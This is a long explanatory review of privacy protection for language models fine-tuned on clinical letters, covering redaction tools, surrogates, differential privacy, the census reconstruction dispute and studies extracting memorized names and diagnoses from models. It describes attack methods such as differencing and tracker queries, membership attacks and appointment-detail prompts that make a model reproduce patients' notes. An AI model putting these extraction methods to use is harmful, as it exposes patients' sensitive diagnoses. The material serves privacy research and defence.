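Burkin's tool, DeidSharp, combines rules, a trained model and a language model. The language model reads each note in overlapping chunks of 2,000 characters and lists the identifiers it finds. The software then looks for each item in the note and discards any that the language model invented. DeidSharp removes everything that any detector reports, and if a detector fails, it returns nothing. On the nursing notes Burkin used for development, the rules alone found 26% of identifiers, the trained model 87% and the language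 model 96%. Together they found 98.7%. Asking the language model to check its own findings was a mistake, because it rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers.

The second step is to mask what the detectors found. Lukas and colleagues replaced every identifier with the same blank marker, which removes the most information. A tag such as "name" or "location" makes the sentence easier to understand. A consistent pseudonym preserves still more, because a reader can follow one person through several letters. However, an attacker can also collect clues about that person from all of them.

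Many pipelines then replace the masked items with realistic substitutes, called surrogates. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,381 clinical notes from Stanford. They replaced names with credible names of the same form, and record numbers with others of the same length and structure. They moved all of a patient's dates by the same amount, between 3 and 90 days, so that the time between an operation and a check-up stayed correct.

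Surrogates also hide the detectors' mistakes. Suppose the clinic's letters contain 20,000 names and the software misses 200. Every name still visible is real if the software replaces the rest with tags, but only one in a hundred is real if it uses surrogates, and the real names look no different from the invented ones. A model fine-tuned on the letters with surrogates would learn mostly invented names, so an attacker who extracted a name would have little reason to believe it was real. The clinic can estimate the share of real names by checking a sample.

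### What current tools find

Researchers judge a detector by its recall, the share of real identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of its findings that are real identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) treats recall as the main measure of safety, because a missed identifier may expose a patient, while a false alarm only makes the text less useful.

Recall varies a good deal by type of identifier. Posada and colleagues trained a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports results for a Dutch-language model on hospital notes.

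| Type of identifier | Recall, Posada and colleagues' small model | Recall, MedDeID's Dutch-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 94% | 99.9% |
| Patients' names | 88% | 100% |
| Names of doctors or other caregivers | 90% | 99.4% |
| Hospitals and other healthcare organisations | 79% | 94.7% |
| Ages (with birth dates in MedDeID) | 78% | 99.4% |
| Locations (patient and caregiver addresses in MedDeID) | 55% | 100% |
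| Professions | not a category | 72.7% |

The columns are not directly comparable because Posada and colleagues chose notes for their variety and counted an identifier as found only if the model had marked at least 80% of its characters. But larger models also missed many locations, and none of the four they tested found more than 66%.

The MedDeID results show how good redaction can be in favourable conditions. Two human annotators found 99.3% and 98.8% of the dates, slightly fewer than the model did. Professions were much harder to find, although that result is based on only 31 mentions. Two of the other tools tested found none. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018) reported that professions and locations were among the hardest types of identifier in contests held in 2014 and 2016, and cited 95% as the usual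 rule of thumb for acceptable accuracy.

Detection depends on an identifier's context as well as its type. In discharge summaries, Burkin's tool found 99.96% of the identifiers whose type was clear from the context, but only 89% of names without such cues. In its most cautious setting, the tool missed only 10 of 889 identifiers in a separate set of nursing notes, but this caution led it to flag so much other text that only a little over half of what it flagged was identifying.

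Results for one hospital may not hold for another, so the clinic would have to test any tool on its own letters. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) found that a language model caught 99% of the identifying tokens in a set of referral letters and 94% in a set of discharge summaries. They warn that studies in this field use such different data and measures that their results are hard to compare.

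### Redaction in fine-tuned models

None of these figures measures what a model reveals after training. Lukas and colleagues measured this in 2023 with GPT-2, a small generative model by today's standards. They fine-tuned versions with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on three collections: about 118,000 passages from cases before the European Court of Human Rights, a sample of emails from the energy company Enron, and about 79,000 online reviews of healthcare providers.

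The researchers trained some models without protection and others with differential privacy. They also trained models on text redacted using two automatic taggers, which searched for 21 types of detail, from names to sums of money. To extract names, they had each model write about four million tokens from an empty prompt. An unprotected model of 774 million parameters produced 23% of the names in the court cases, 7% of those in the e-mails and 14% of those in the reviews. The smallest model produced only 9% of the names in the court cases. Names that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often.

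The table compares the defences for the 774-million-parameter model on the court cases. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. The last row gives the probability that a membership attack scores a random training sentence above a random one from outside the training data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | No protection | Differential privacy | Redaction | Both |
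|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Share of training names extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of extracted names that were in the training data | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing names reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right name chosen from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Success of membership attack | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Redaction protected names better than differential privacy did in every test. With redaction, an attacker choosing among 100 candidates did no better than random guessing. Redaction also raised perplexity, though part of the increase may come from losing the names. When Lukas and colleagues masked the names in the unprotected model's output, its perplexity rose from 9 to 14.

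However, Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to redact the text and to detect leaks, because they had no large collection of text with identifiers marked by hand. If the taggers missed a name during redaction, they could easily miss it again in the model's output. The zeros therefore show that models do not repeat the names that redaction catches, but the experiment cannot measure how often they repeat the names it misses. The membership result of 0.82 does not depend on recognising names, and it shows that the redacted model still carried traces of individual sentences.

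### Why an earlier test found so little

One could argue that the few names redaction misses do little harm, because a model rarely connects a name with an illness. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) offer some support in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* They trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words, on notes from an intensive-care database. The notes no longer contained names, so the researchers inserted invented ones to imitate unredacted records. They then tried to recover the conditions of 27,906 patients.

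In the first test, researchers gave BERT a patient's name and ranked possible diagnoses by how well each filled a gap in a sentence. A true diagnosis outranked a false one 61% of the time. Ranking diagnoses by how common they were did far better, at 93%. The researchers also trained a second model to read diagnoses from BERT's internal representations. It scored 92% with the patient's name and 93% without it, so the name added nothing. Another test tried to detect whether BERT had seen a particular name in training, and it did no better than chance.

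But this is weak evidence about current generative models. BERT predicts missing words from the text on both sides and is poor at writing continuous text, whereas a generative model can write whole passages. Lehman and colleagues warned that generative models might memorize more, and that larger models could raise the risk. Their notes were also an easy case for privacy, since only 0.3% of sentences contained a patient's last name. When they had BERT generate text, 24% of the sentences that named a patient also mentioned one of that patient's real conditions, but they could not tell whether BERT had memorized the pairs or was naming common conditions. They still advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified data.

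### Words that can be listed and found

The case for redaction rests on the assumption that re-identification risk lies in particular words, which people can list in advance and software can find. That assumption is largely true for names and record numbers. It was also a reasonable basis for Safe Harbor in 2000, when HHS expected hospitals to remove free text because it would have little or no value in de-identified data.

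The clinic needs the free text because its model has to learn how doctors write letters. By 2012 HHS had made clear that Safe Harbor applies to free text, and warned that a doctor's account of a patient's history or lifestyle may be enough to identify them. The clinic can add occupations to its list and have the software delete the word "beekeeper". To protect the beekeeper fully, the software would also have to recognise a remark about his hives as an identifier.

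## The case for limiting what any one record can change

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model, without needing to recognise which words identify a person. If the training data includes a beekeeper's letter, the limit covers the whole letter, including any remark about his hives that redaction software would miss. Computer scientists originally developed the method for confidential databases that outsiders could query.

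### Attacks by counting

Suppose the clinic lets anyone ask for counts from its 10,000 letters but shows nobody the letters. The neighbour asks how many patients have the rare disease, and the answer is 38. They then ask how many patients have it and are not beekeepers from the village, and the answer is 37. Because the village has only one beekeeper, the two counts together reveal his diagnosis, in what is called a differencing attack.

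The clinic could refuse any count below 100, but it would also have to refuse counts above 9,900, because subtracting one of those from the total of 10,000 gives a small count. In *The Tracker* (1979), Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed how an attacker can get around such a rule by adding a harmless condition, which they called a tracker, to a forbidden question. Suppose 5,200 of the patients are women. The attacker asks how many patients are either women or beekeepers from the village who have the disease, and gets 5,201. Asking the same question with men in place of women gives 4,800. Together, the two counts include every patient at least once, and anyone who fits the forbidden description twice. They add up to 10,001, one more than the number of patients, so exactly one patient fits.

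Slightly inaccurate answers don't solve the problem either, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). In their simplified database, each patient has one secret value, such as whether they have the disease, and each query asks how many people in a chosen group have it. Suppose every answer is within 50 of the truth. An attacker with answers for every possible group looks for any list of patients' values that gives counts within 50 of all those answers. Among patients who have the disease but are listed as healthy, the true count is the size of the group and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within 50 of the same answer, so the group has at most 100 members. The same limit applies to healthy patients listed as ill, so the list is wrong about at most 200 of the 10,000 patients.

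Dinur and Nissim also proved that asking about a feasible number of randomly chosen groups, rather than every possible group, is enough to rebuild almost the whole database if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of patients, which here is 100. To prevent this, a database that answers many questions must either give rougher answers or eventually stop answering.

### The definition

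Dinur and Nissim's result left open how much noise is enough. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith answered with differential privacy. Let M be a randomised algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any output, to a factor of at most about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. A second parameter, δ, is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. The probabilities come from randomness in the algorithm, so the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows.

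For a count, the clinic can achieve ε = 0.1 by adding random noise that shifts the answer up or down by about 10 on average. The neighbour's two answers might then be 45 and 29, and the neighbour would learn almost nothing about the beekeeper from the difference. Someone who could ask each question 10,000 times would average the noise away. But the clinic can anticipate this, because the ε values of separate answers add up, a property called composition. Those 20,000 answers would have a total ε of 2,000, which gives no protection.

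A model trained with differential privacy has an advantage over such a database, because even a million queries to it do not increase ε. The guarantee covers the finished parameters, and therefore anything people later do with them.

The definition also turns the earlier test, in which the clinic retrained its model without the beekeeper's letter, into a precise limit. In that example, fine-tuning raised the probability of naming his disease from 0.0004 to 0.34, a factor of 850. If the probability would have stayed at 0.0004 without his letter, then training with an ε below 6.7 would rule out such a rise, on average over training runs and ignoring δ.

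### How private training works

The usual method modifies ordinary training, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the software:

1. draws a random batch of letters
2. calculates, for each letter separately, the adjustment that would make its text more probable
3. shrinks any adjustment longer than a fixed limit down to that limit, which is called clipping
4. adds up the clipped adjustments, and adds random noise in proportion to the limit
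5. changes the parameters according to the noisy total.

The software then uses composition to work out the ε for all the steps together.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the noise in any one direction is typically about 5. The beekeeper's letter is unusual, so its adjustment might have a length of 12. Clipping reduces it to 1, and the noise hides it. But if a hundred letters in the batch describe sting allergies and push the parameters the same way, their total can reach 100, well above the noise. The model can therefore learn what many letters have in common while learning very little from any one of them. The drawback for the doctors is that the model will also learn little about a disease that appears in only one letter.

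### Three comparisons

Some researchers question whether the influence of one record is the right thing to measure. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) compares three measures of risk using a medical analogy. Absolute risk is like a patient's chance of dying within some number of months. A prior-to-posterior comparison is like comparing that chance before and after a treatment. A counterfactual comparison is like a clinical trial, which compares people who received the treatment with similar people who did not. Differential privacy uses the counterfactual comparison, between a world where the dataset includes a person's record and one where it does not.

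Invented figures for the neighbour's beliefs about the beekeeper show how far the measures can diverge:

| | Sting allergy | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's confidence before using any model | 10% | 1% |
| After using a model trained without his letter | 58% | 1% |
| After using the clinic's model | 60% | 90% |
| **Absolute risk** | 60% | 90% |
| **Prior-to-posterior change** | 50 points | 89 points |
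| **Counterfactual difference** | 2 points | 89 points |

All three measures flag the disease. Only the counterfactual comparison shows that the neighbour learned about the allergy almost entirely from other beekeepers' letters.

Absolute risk can be defined with or without linking. With linking, it is the probability that an attacker identifies the target's released record and also infers the target's secret. This version needs released records, or a release from which someone could rebuild them, so it cannot cover a set of regression coefficients or a trained model. Without linking, it is the probability that the attacker infers the secret about someone in the data. That version can cover a model, as can the other two measures, because all three depend on what the attacker believes and not on the form of the release.

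Jarmin and colleagues object to absolute risk mainly because it counts what the attacker already knew as risk from the release. If the neighbour is already 95% sure of the diagnosis, the absolute risk is 95% even if the clinic publishes something useless. They also point to Montana, where 89% of the population was white in 2010. Anyone who knows this can guess a resident's race with 89% accuracy, so a strict limit on absolute risk could stop the Census Bureau from publishing the state's racial composition.

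They score the measures against 13 requirements. No method that protects confidentiality can meet one of these, support for unlimited accurate analyses. Of the other 12, the counterfactual comparison has a working demonstration for nine, the prior-to-posterior comparison for eight, absolute risk without linking for three, and absolute risk with linking for one. But these counts depend on which requirements are on the list. One is that general inferences should not count as disclosure, which is the main idea behind the counterfactual comparison. Reporting how likely an attacker is to be right is not among the requirements.

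V. Joseph Hotz and colleagues wanted to measure that probability in *Balancing Data Privacy and Usability in the Federal Statistical System* (2022). They proposed absolute risk with linking and called for a moratorium on differential privacy. According to Jarmin and colleagues, Hotz's group argued that differential privacy does not let an agency weigh the drawbacks of a new release against its benefits, and that it prevents researchers from computing a practically unlimited number of statistics.

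The second complaint applies to every method, since Dinur and Nissim's result does not depend on how an agency protects its data. Jarmin and colleagues reply to the first that ε measures the added risk of each release and that an agency can weigh this against the benefit, as the Census Bureau did in 2020. But Hotz and colleagues have a point about harm, because a rise in an attacker's confidence from 0.01% to 0.1% is very different from a rise from 5% to 50%, though both are tenfold. Jarmin and colleagues accept this and suggest it as a subject for research. The clinic needs the counterfactual comparison to learn what the beekeeper's letter contributed, and an absolute probability to decide whether the result is tolerable.

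### What the census reconstruction showed

Much of this dispute concerns the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau had swapped some households between areas and then published detailed tables for census blocks, which can have very few residents. To simulate an attack, its researchers later searched for lists of residents that would produce these tables, with each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They then matched these records to names and addresses in four commercial databases and, as a worst case, in the bureau's own confidential file. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) acknowledges that rebuilding such records is not itself a disclosure, since they have no names.

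Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, disputes the best-known result, that an attacker with an accurate outside file could re-identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population. He argues that a practically infinite number of lists fit the published tables, and that each would assign different identities to the records. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper simulated random guessing in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) and found that it would produce most of the reported matches between rebuilt and real records. They compared the bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group.

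A guessing baseline matters because many neighbourhoods are homogeneous. If 27 of a block's 30 residents are the same race, someone who guesses that race for everybody is right 90% of the time without reconstructing any records. But the guess is wrong for the other three, who are the people an attack could reveal something new about.

The bureau's side answered both objections in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), reporting that an attacker could verify from published data alone that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. In those blocks, the attack inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people who differed from the most common group on their block, so guessing that group would have been wrong for all of them. The researchers also found that applying the 2020 protections, which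 use differential privacy, to the 2010 data greatly reduced the attack's success.

The 58% figure is a poor measure of harm because it includes many people whose race an attacker could have guessed. The result for people who differ from their neighbours is much stronger evidence that the 2010 protections failed, though it assumes the attacker already knows their address, age and sex. The critics' demand for a control group also supports measuring how much a release adds to the risk, rather than the absolute risk.

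### From ε to an attacker's chance of success

An attacker's chance of success depends on how well they could guess beforehand. Let p₀ be the probability of success without the model. For an attacker who tries to recover a record or a missing detail, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, who argue that such limits do not bound extraction, give the bound as

Pr(success) ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

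Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) prove the version without δ in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*. In this version, the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε.

Suppose the neighbour has a 1% chance of guessing the beekeeper's diagnosis, or odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 8, they could rise to 2,981 to 99, or about 97%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The table gives the maximum probability for other starting points, ignoring δ.

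| Chance of guessing beforehand | Maximum at ε = 1 | Maximum at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, such as whether someone's record was in the data | 73% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 1 in a billion, such as a random nine-digit number | 3 in a billion | 3 in a million |

The same ε can therefore protect a random account number well and a diagnosis badly. Swanberg and colleagues calculate the ε needed to keep an attacker's gain to no more than 5% of the possible improvement over guessing. An ε of 17.8 is enough for a random nine-digit number, but the most guessable names in the Enron e-mails require 2.37, and nine-digit passwords require 0.25 because so many people choose 123456789.

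Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, describe the same relationship as a threshold: differential privacy reliably prevents extraction only if the secret is hard enough to guess. By their formula, keeping a single guess below a 5% chance of success at ε = 8 requires that nobody could have guessed the secret beforehand with a probability above about 1 in 60,000. A neighbour could guess most diagnoses more easily than that.

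Actual attacks may fall well short of the bound, as Swanberg and colleagues' attack did at ε = 10 when they fine-tuned GPT-2 privately on 100 invented secrets. A more detailed analysis of the noise can also lower the bound itself. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, examined the state-level data from the 2020 census, for which ε is 10.6. An attacker's chance of inferring an attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points according to a standard calculation, but by at most 52 points according to their method. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, their maximum is less than 0.001 points. A clinic that has to accept a large ε could use such an analysis to show that some attacks would still fail.

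### One letter or one patient

These limits apply to whatever the definition counts as one record. The clinic has one letter per patient, so protecting a letter largely protects a patient. If the beekeeper had five letters from five admissions, an ε of 2 for each would guarantee him only an ε of 10. Protecting individual records gives the weakest guarantee to the people with the most records, as *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) points out, and in a hospital these are often the sickest patients.

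The clinic could instead treat all of a patient's letters as one unit, though this would usually require more noise or less data per patient. It would also have to decide whom a letter belongs to when it mentions several people. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) discusses this problem for e-mails and chats. If a company assigns each e-mail only to its sender, the guarantee for each person does not cover what other people's e-mails reveal about them. Likewise, if a letter about the beekeeper's wife mentions his illness, protecting his own letters as a unit would not cover that mention.

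VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy, shows how repetition can weaken that protection. Its guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM*, explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. The technical report, *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), adds that repeated sequences count as separate units and that the training data could include the same document up to seven times.

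Google tested about a million passages drawn evenly from VaultGemma's training data and found no memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first half of a passage, VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2, a non-private model with about twice as many parameters. They could not check which passages were in VaultGemma's training data. Their result is compatible with the privacy guarantee, which limits how much any single sequence can change the model but doesn't cover text repeated across sequences.

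Repetition may also help explain why Lukas and colleagues' privately trained model still revealed a few names. Swanberg and colleagues write that such models can still leak a detail if similar data appears elsewhere in the training set, if the surrounding text reveals it, or if it is easy to guess.

### What private fine-tuning costs

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured leakage and the drawbacks of preventing it. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on three tasks, after adding 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers to the training data, each one to 50 times. They trained one version of each model without protection, one with clipping but no noise, and one with clipping and noise at ε = 5. They then gave each model the text that preceded an address or number and checked whether the model produced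 it.

Without protection, Gemma 2 reproduced 47% of the details it had seen five times and 88% of those it had seen ten times. Clipping alone increased the number of copies needed for a leak but did not prevent leaks. With it, Llama 3.2 reproduced almost nothing at ten copies but everything at 50. With both clipping and noise, the four models reproduced none of the details in 9,600 attempts, even at 50 copies. The privacy guarantee would not have ruled out leaks at that level, because 50 copies at ε = 5 allow a total ε of 250.

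The table shows the loss of accuracy on a task in which the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Model | No protection | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 79% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 87% | 86% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 75% | 78% | 58% |
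| VaultGemma (1 billion) | 54% | 64% | 32% |

Nearly all of the accuracy loss came from the noise. Noor and colleagues kept the comparison clean by using the same batch size and number of passes through the data for every version. But private training works better with much larger batches, so a clinic that adjusted these settings could probably lose less accuracy.

Whether a record was used in fine-tuning is harder to hide than a phone number. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured the success of membership attacks, where a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. For a model with one billion parameters and fine-tuning data unlike its original training text, the attack averaged 0.98 without protection, 0.73 at ε = 8 and 0.61 at ε = 0.1. The last figure is odd, because an ε of 0.1 should allow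 a score of at most about 0.525. Some of the apparent success probably comes from other causes, such as reporting the best of several attack settings or differences between the texts used in fine-tuning and those that were not.

Private training reduced leakage more consistently than the other defences in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), but did not eliminate it. The value of ε also does not fully predict what a particular model will leak. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models with the same ε and δ can differ widely in how much they memorize, depending on the training settings, and that choosing those settings for the best performance often increases memorization.

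## What attackers know beforehand and how much it helps

Differential privacy limits what attackers can learn, whatever they already know. Without that guarantee, or with an ε too large to give much protection, the clinic has to consider what its likely attackers already know and how much that knowledge would help them.

When the neighbour searches a dataset, each correct detail they already know lets them rule out letters that do not fit, so correct knowledge never makes the search harder.

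A neighbour who has the model instead of the letters can only put the known details into a prompt, and can't use them to rule letters out. The model may give only a general guess, but if the prompt resembles one letter closely enough, the model may continue it as that letter did. This depends on the wording of the prompt as well as its facts.

### When a unique description reveals nothing

An early experiment showed how easily guesses can be mistaken for disclosures. In *KART*, Nakamura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2021) separated what an attacker knows about the target from other resources, such as similar documents or facts about other patients. They trained BERT on 100,000 hospital records containing invented names and had it generate text that paired names with diseases. The pairs were correct 1.3% of the time when the attacker already knew the patients' names, and never when the attacker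 had to produce the names too.

Some attackers also had a copy of the records without the names, which they used to discard implausible pairs. This raised the share of correct pairs to 3.5%, though the number of correct pairs stayed the same. But a model trained on records without names did almost as well, with 1.2% and 3.1%, so most of the correct pairs were probably guesses.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, tested whether a unique description works on a model as it does on a file. They trained a small model (50 million parameters) on the hospital histories of 228,508 patients, recorded as sequences of coded events, such as diagnoses and medications, instead of prose. For 300 patients with depression, they prompted the model with the shortest opening stretch of the patient's history that matched no other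 patient in the training data. No prompt included the depression code.

In a file, the details in such a prompt would be enough to find the patient's record. At its best stage of training, the model produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for these patients and 16.8% for similar patients outside the training data. Longer prompts improved its predictions of the next 100 events almost equally for both groups. Even with the longest prompts, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on patients in the training data.

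The prompts about depression were short, and the diagnosis may come much later in a patient's history than the text the model generated. But a separate test also found only weak memorization. Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of each history and trained a second model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this model scored 0.549 at recovering the labels of its training patients. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, so the test could detect strong memorization.

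### Real patients and six tiers of knowledge

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found a much larger effect in a model trained on doctors' notes. They further trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from small family practices in the United States. The notes still contained names. They chose patients with at least one of six sensitive entries in their records: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion.

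They then prompted the model to write a note about a patient, using one of six tiers of knowledge:

- public facts, namely age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children
- public facts and the patient's name
- public facts, name and a list of medications
- details of the latest appointment, namely the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice
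- appointment details and the reason for the visit
- appointment details, the reason for the visit and the doctor's account of the present illness.

A billing clerk, a household member or anyone who sees an appointment reminder could know the details in the fourth tier. The researchers removed medications that would give away the diagnosis and left out patients whose reason for the visit or account of the illness mentioned it.

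A token counted as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in the patient's own notes. The copied share of a generated note rose from 4.8% with public facts to 85.6% at the highest tier of attacker knowledge. The largest increase came with the appointment details, before the attacker had any of the medical text. With those details, 95.9% of generated notes contained copied text. That text came from an average of 2.8 different notes about the patient, so details of one visit could bring up text from other visits.

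Much of this text revealed little, because doctors often paste in standard passages, such as a list of symptoms the patient does not have. With appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens came from such templates, as did about 87.5% in the part of the note that reviews symptoms. Nearly half of the copied passages (45%) also appeared in other patients' notes, some in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. The 36% and the 45% overlap, so they cannot be added, but both show that counting copied words overstates the harm.

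To measure whether the notes revealed diagnoses, Ronaghi and colleagues selected 400 patients for each diagnosis, half of whom were in the training data. About half of each group had the diagnosis, and the researchers matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. A second language model, GPT-5, classified each generated note as attributing the diagnosis to the patient, denying it or leaving it unclear. A human check found that GPT-5 often inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone, so the researchers reviewed all of those classifications by hand and reversed most.

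They scored the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows averages over the six diagnoses.

| What the attacker knows | AUROC for patients in the training data | Advantage over patients outside it |
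|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Public facts and name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| Public facts, name and medications | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Appointment details | 0.739 | 0.223 |

The last column gives the counterfactual comparison for groups of patients. The 0.593 in the third row reflects almost entirely general inference rather than a leak, because the model did almost as well for patients whose notes were not in its training data. With appointment details, the average for patients outside the training data was only about 0.52, so the training notes must account for most of that result.

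The effect varied by diagnosis. With appointment details, AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, but only 0.58 for depression, which was not clearly better than chance. Stibbe and colleagues also found no leak of depression diagnoses, so their result might have differed for another diagnosis.

Knowing more than the appointment details gave the attacker no further advantage. The average AUROC was about 0.72 when the attacker also knew the reason for the visit, and 0.71 in the highest tier, even though the model copied the most text there. The comparison is inexact because these tiers exclude some patients, but it is further evidence that a model can copy more text without revealing more about diagnoses.

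The training also favoured memorization. Ronaghi and colleagues tested the model after three passes through the notes, although its predictions of new notes had been getting worse since the first. A clinic that stopped after one pass, or removed the names, would probably see less leakage. The researchers describe their results as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of their usual size.

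### How often a revealed diagnosis would be right

With appointment details, every note that attributed HIV to a patient in the training data was correct, a positive predictive value of 100%. But the researchers had chosen the test patients so that about half would have the diagnosis. After they corrected some labels, 45.5% of the test patients from the training data had HIV, compared with 0.9% of all patients in the training data. When a condition is that rare, even a few false claims can outnumber the true ones.

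The counts can be calculated from the published figures. Of the 200 test patients from the training data, 91 had HIV. Sixty-two of the generated notes either attributed HIV to the patient or denied it, and 49 of these were about patients who had it. The notes attributed HIV to 31 of those 49 patients and to none of the other 13.

The AUROC of 0.82 covers only these 62 notes. Because each verdict is a yes or no, the AUROC equals the average of the share of HIV patients identified (31/49, or 63%) and the share of other patients correctly ruled out (13/13, or 100%). But the attacker would also get notes that do not show whether the patient has HIV. Of all 91 patients with HIV, the model revealed the diagnosis for 31 (34%).

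The model may sometimes make false claims even though the test found none among 109 patients. If it falsely attributed HIV to 1% of patients without it, a test of this size would still find no false claims about a third of the time (0.99¹⁰⁹ = 0.33). A 1% rate is plausible because the published figures for abortion imply one false claim among 99 patients.

Suppose an attacker asks about 10,000 patients from the training data, of whom 1%, or 100, have HIV. The model reveals the diagnosis for 34 of them. It also falsely attributes HIV to 99 of the other 9,900. Only 34 of the 133 claims are correct, or about 26%. In general,

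positive predictive value = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

where s is the share of patients with the diagnosis for whom the model reveals it, f is the share of other patients to whom it falsely attributes it, and p is the prevalence, the share of all patients who have it. The table uses the 34% for s.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Value at 45.5% prevalence | Value at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
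| 0.1% | 99.6% | 77% |
| 1% | 97% | 26% |
| 2.7% | 91% | 11% |

The last row uses the highest rate compatible with the test at 95% confidence. The model would look very accurate in the test group at any of the three rates, but at a realistic prevalence the result ranges from a serious leak to a weak clue.

The leak can still do harm after this correction, because a claim raises the probability of HIV from 1% to 26%. If an attacker's other evidence already puts the probability at 10%, the same claim raises it to 79%. The correction also matters less for more common diagnoses. Abortions appeared in the records of 7.7% of the training patients, and the model revealed 57% of the abortions in the test. At that prevalence, about 83% of its claims that a patient had an abortion would be correct.

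Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model of coded hospital histories on patients in their natural proportions, about 5% of whom had one of a group of sensitive infectious diseases. The AUROC for identifying these patients rose from 0.55 when the prompt contained only demographic facts to 0.74 when it contained the first 50 codes of the patient's record. The higher figure is almost the same as Ronaghi and colleagues' average with appointment details. Yet when Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged every patient for whom such a disease appeared in more than 30% of continuations, they found only 23. About 41% of the flags were correct, and they covered less than 2% of the patients who had such a disease.

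Some of those correct flags were also reasonable inferences. One patient's prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV, and the model predicted HIV. A doctor could have suspected HIV without seeing the patient's other records.

### Appointment details or the opening of a note

Ronaghi and colleagues' appointment prompts differed from the lower-tier prompts in wording as well as facts. In the training data, a note began with the details of the visit, followed by the reason for it. The appointment prompts reproduced this opening and stopped where the next part of the note would start. The prompts with public facts listed those facts and ended with "patient note:", which is not how the training notes began.

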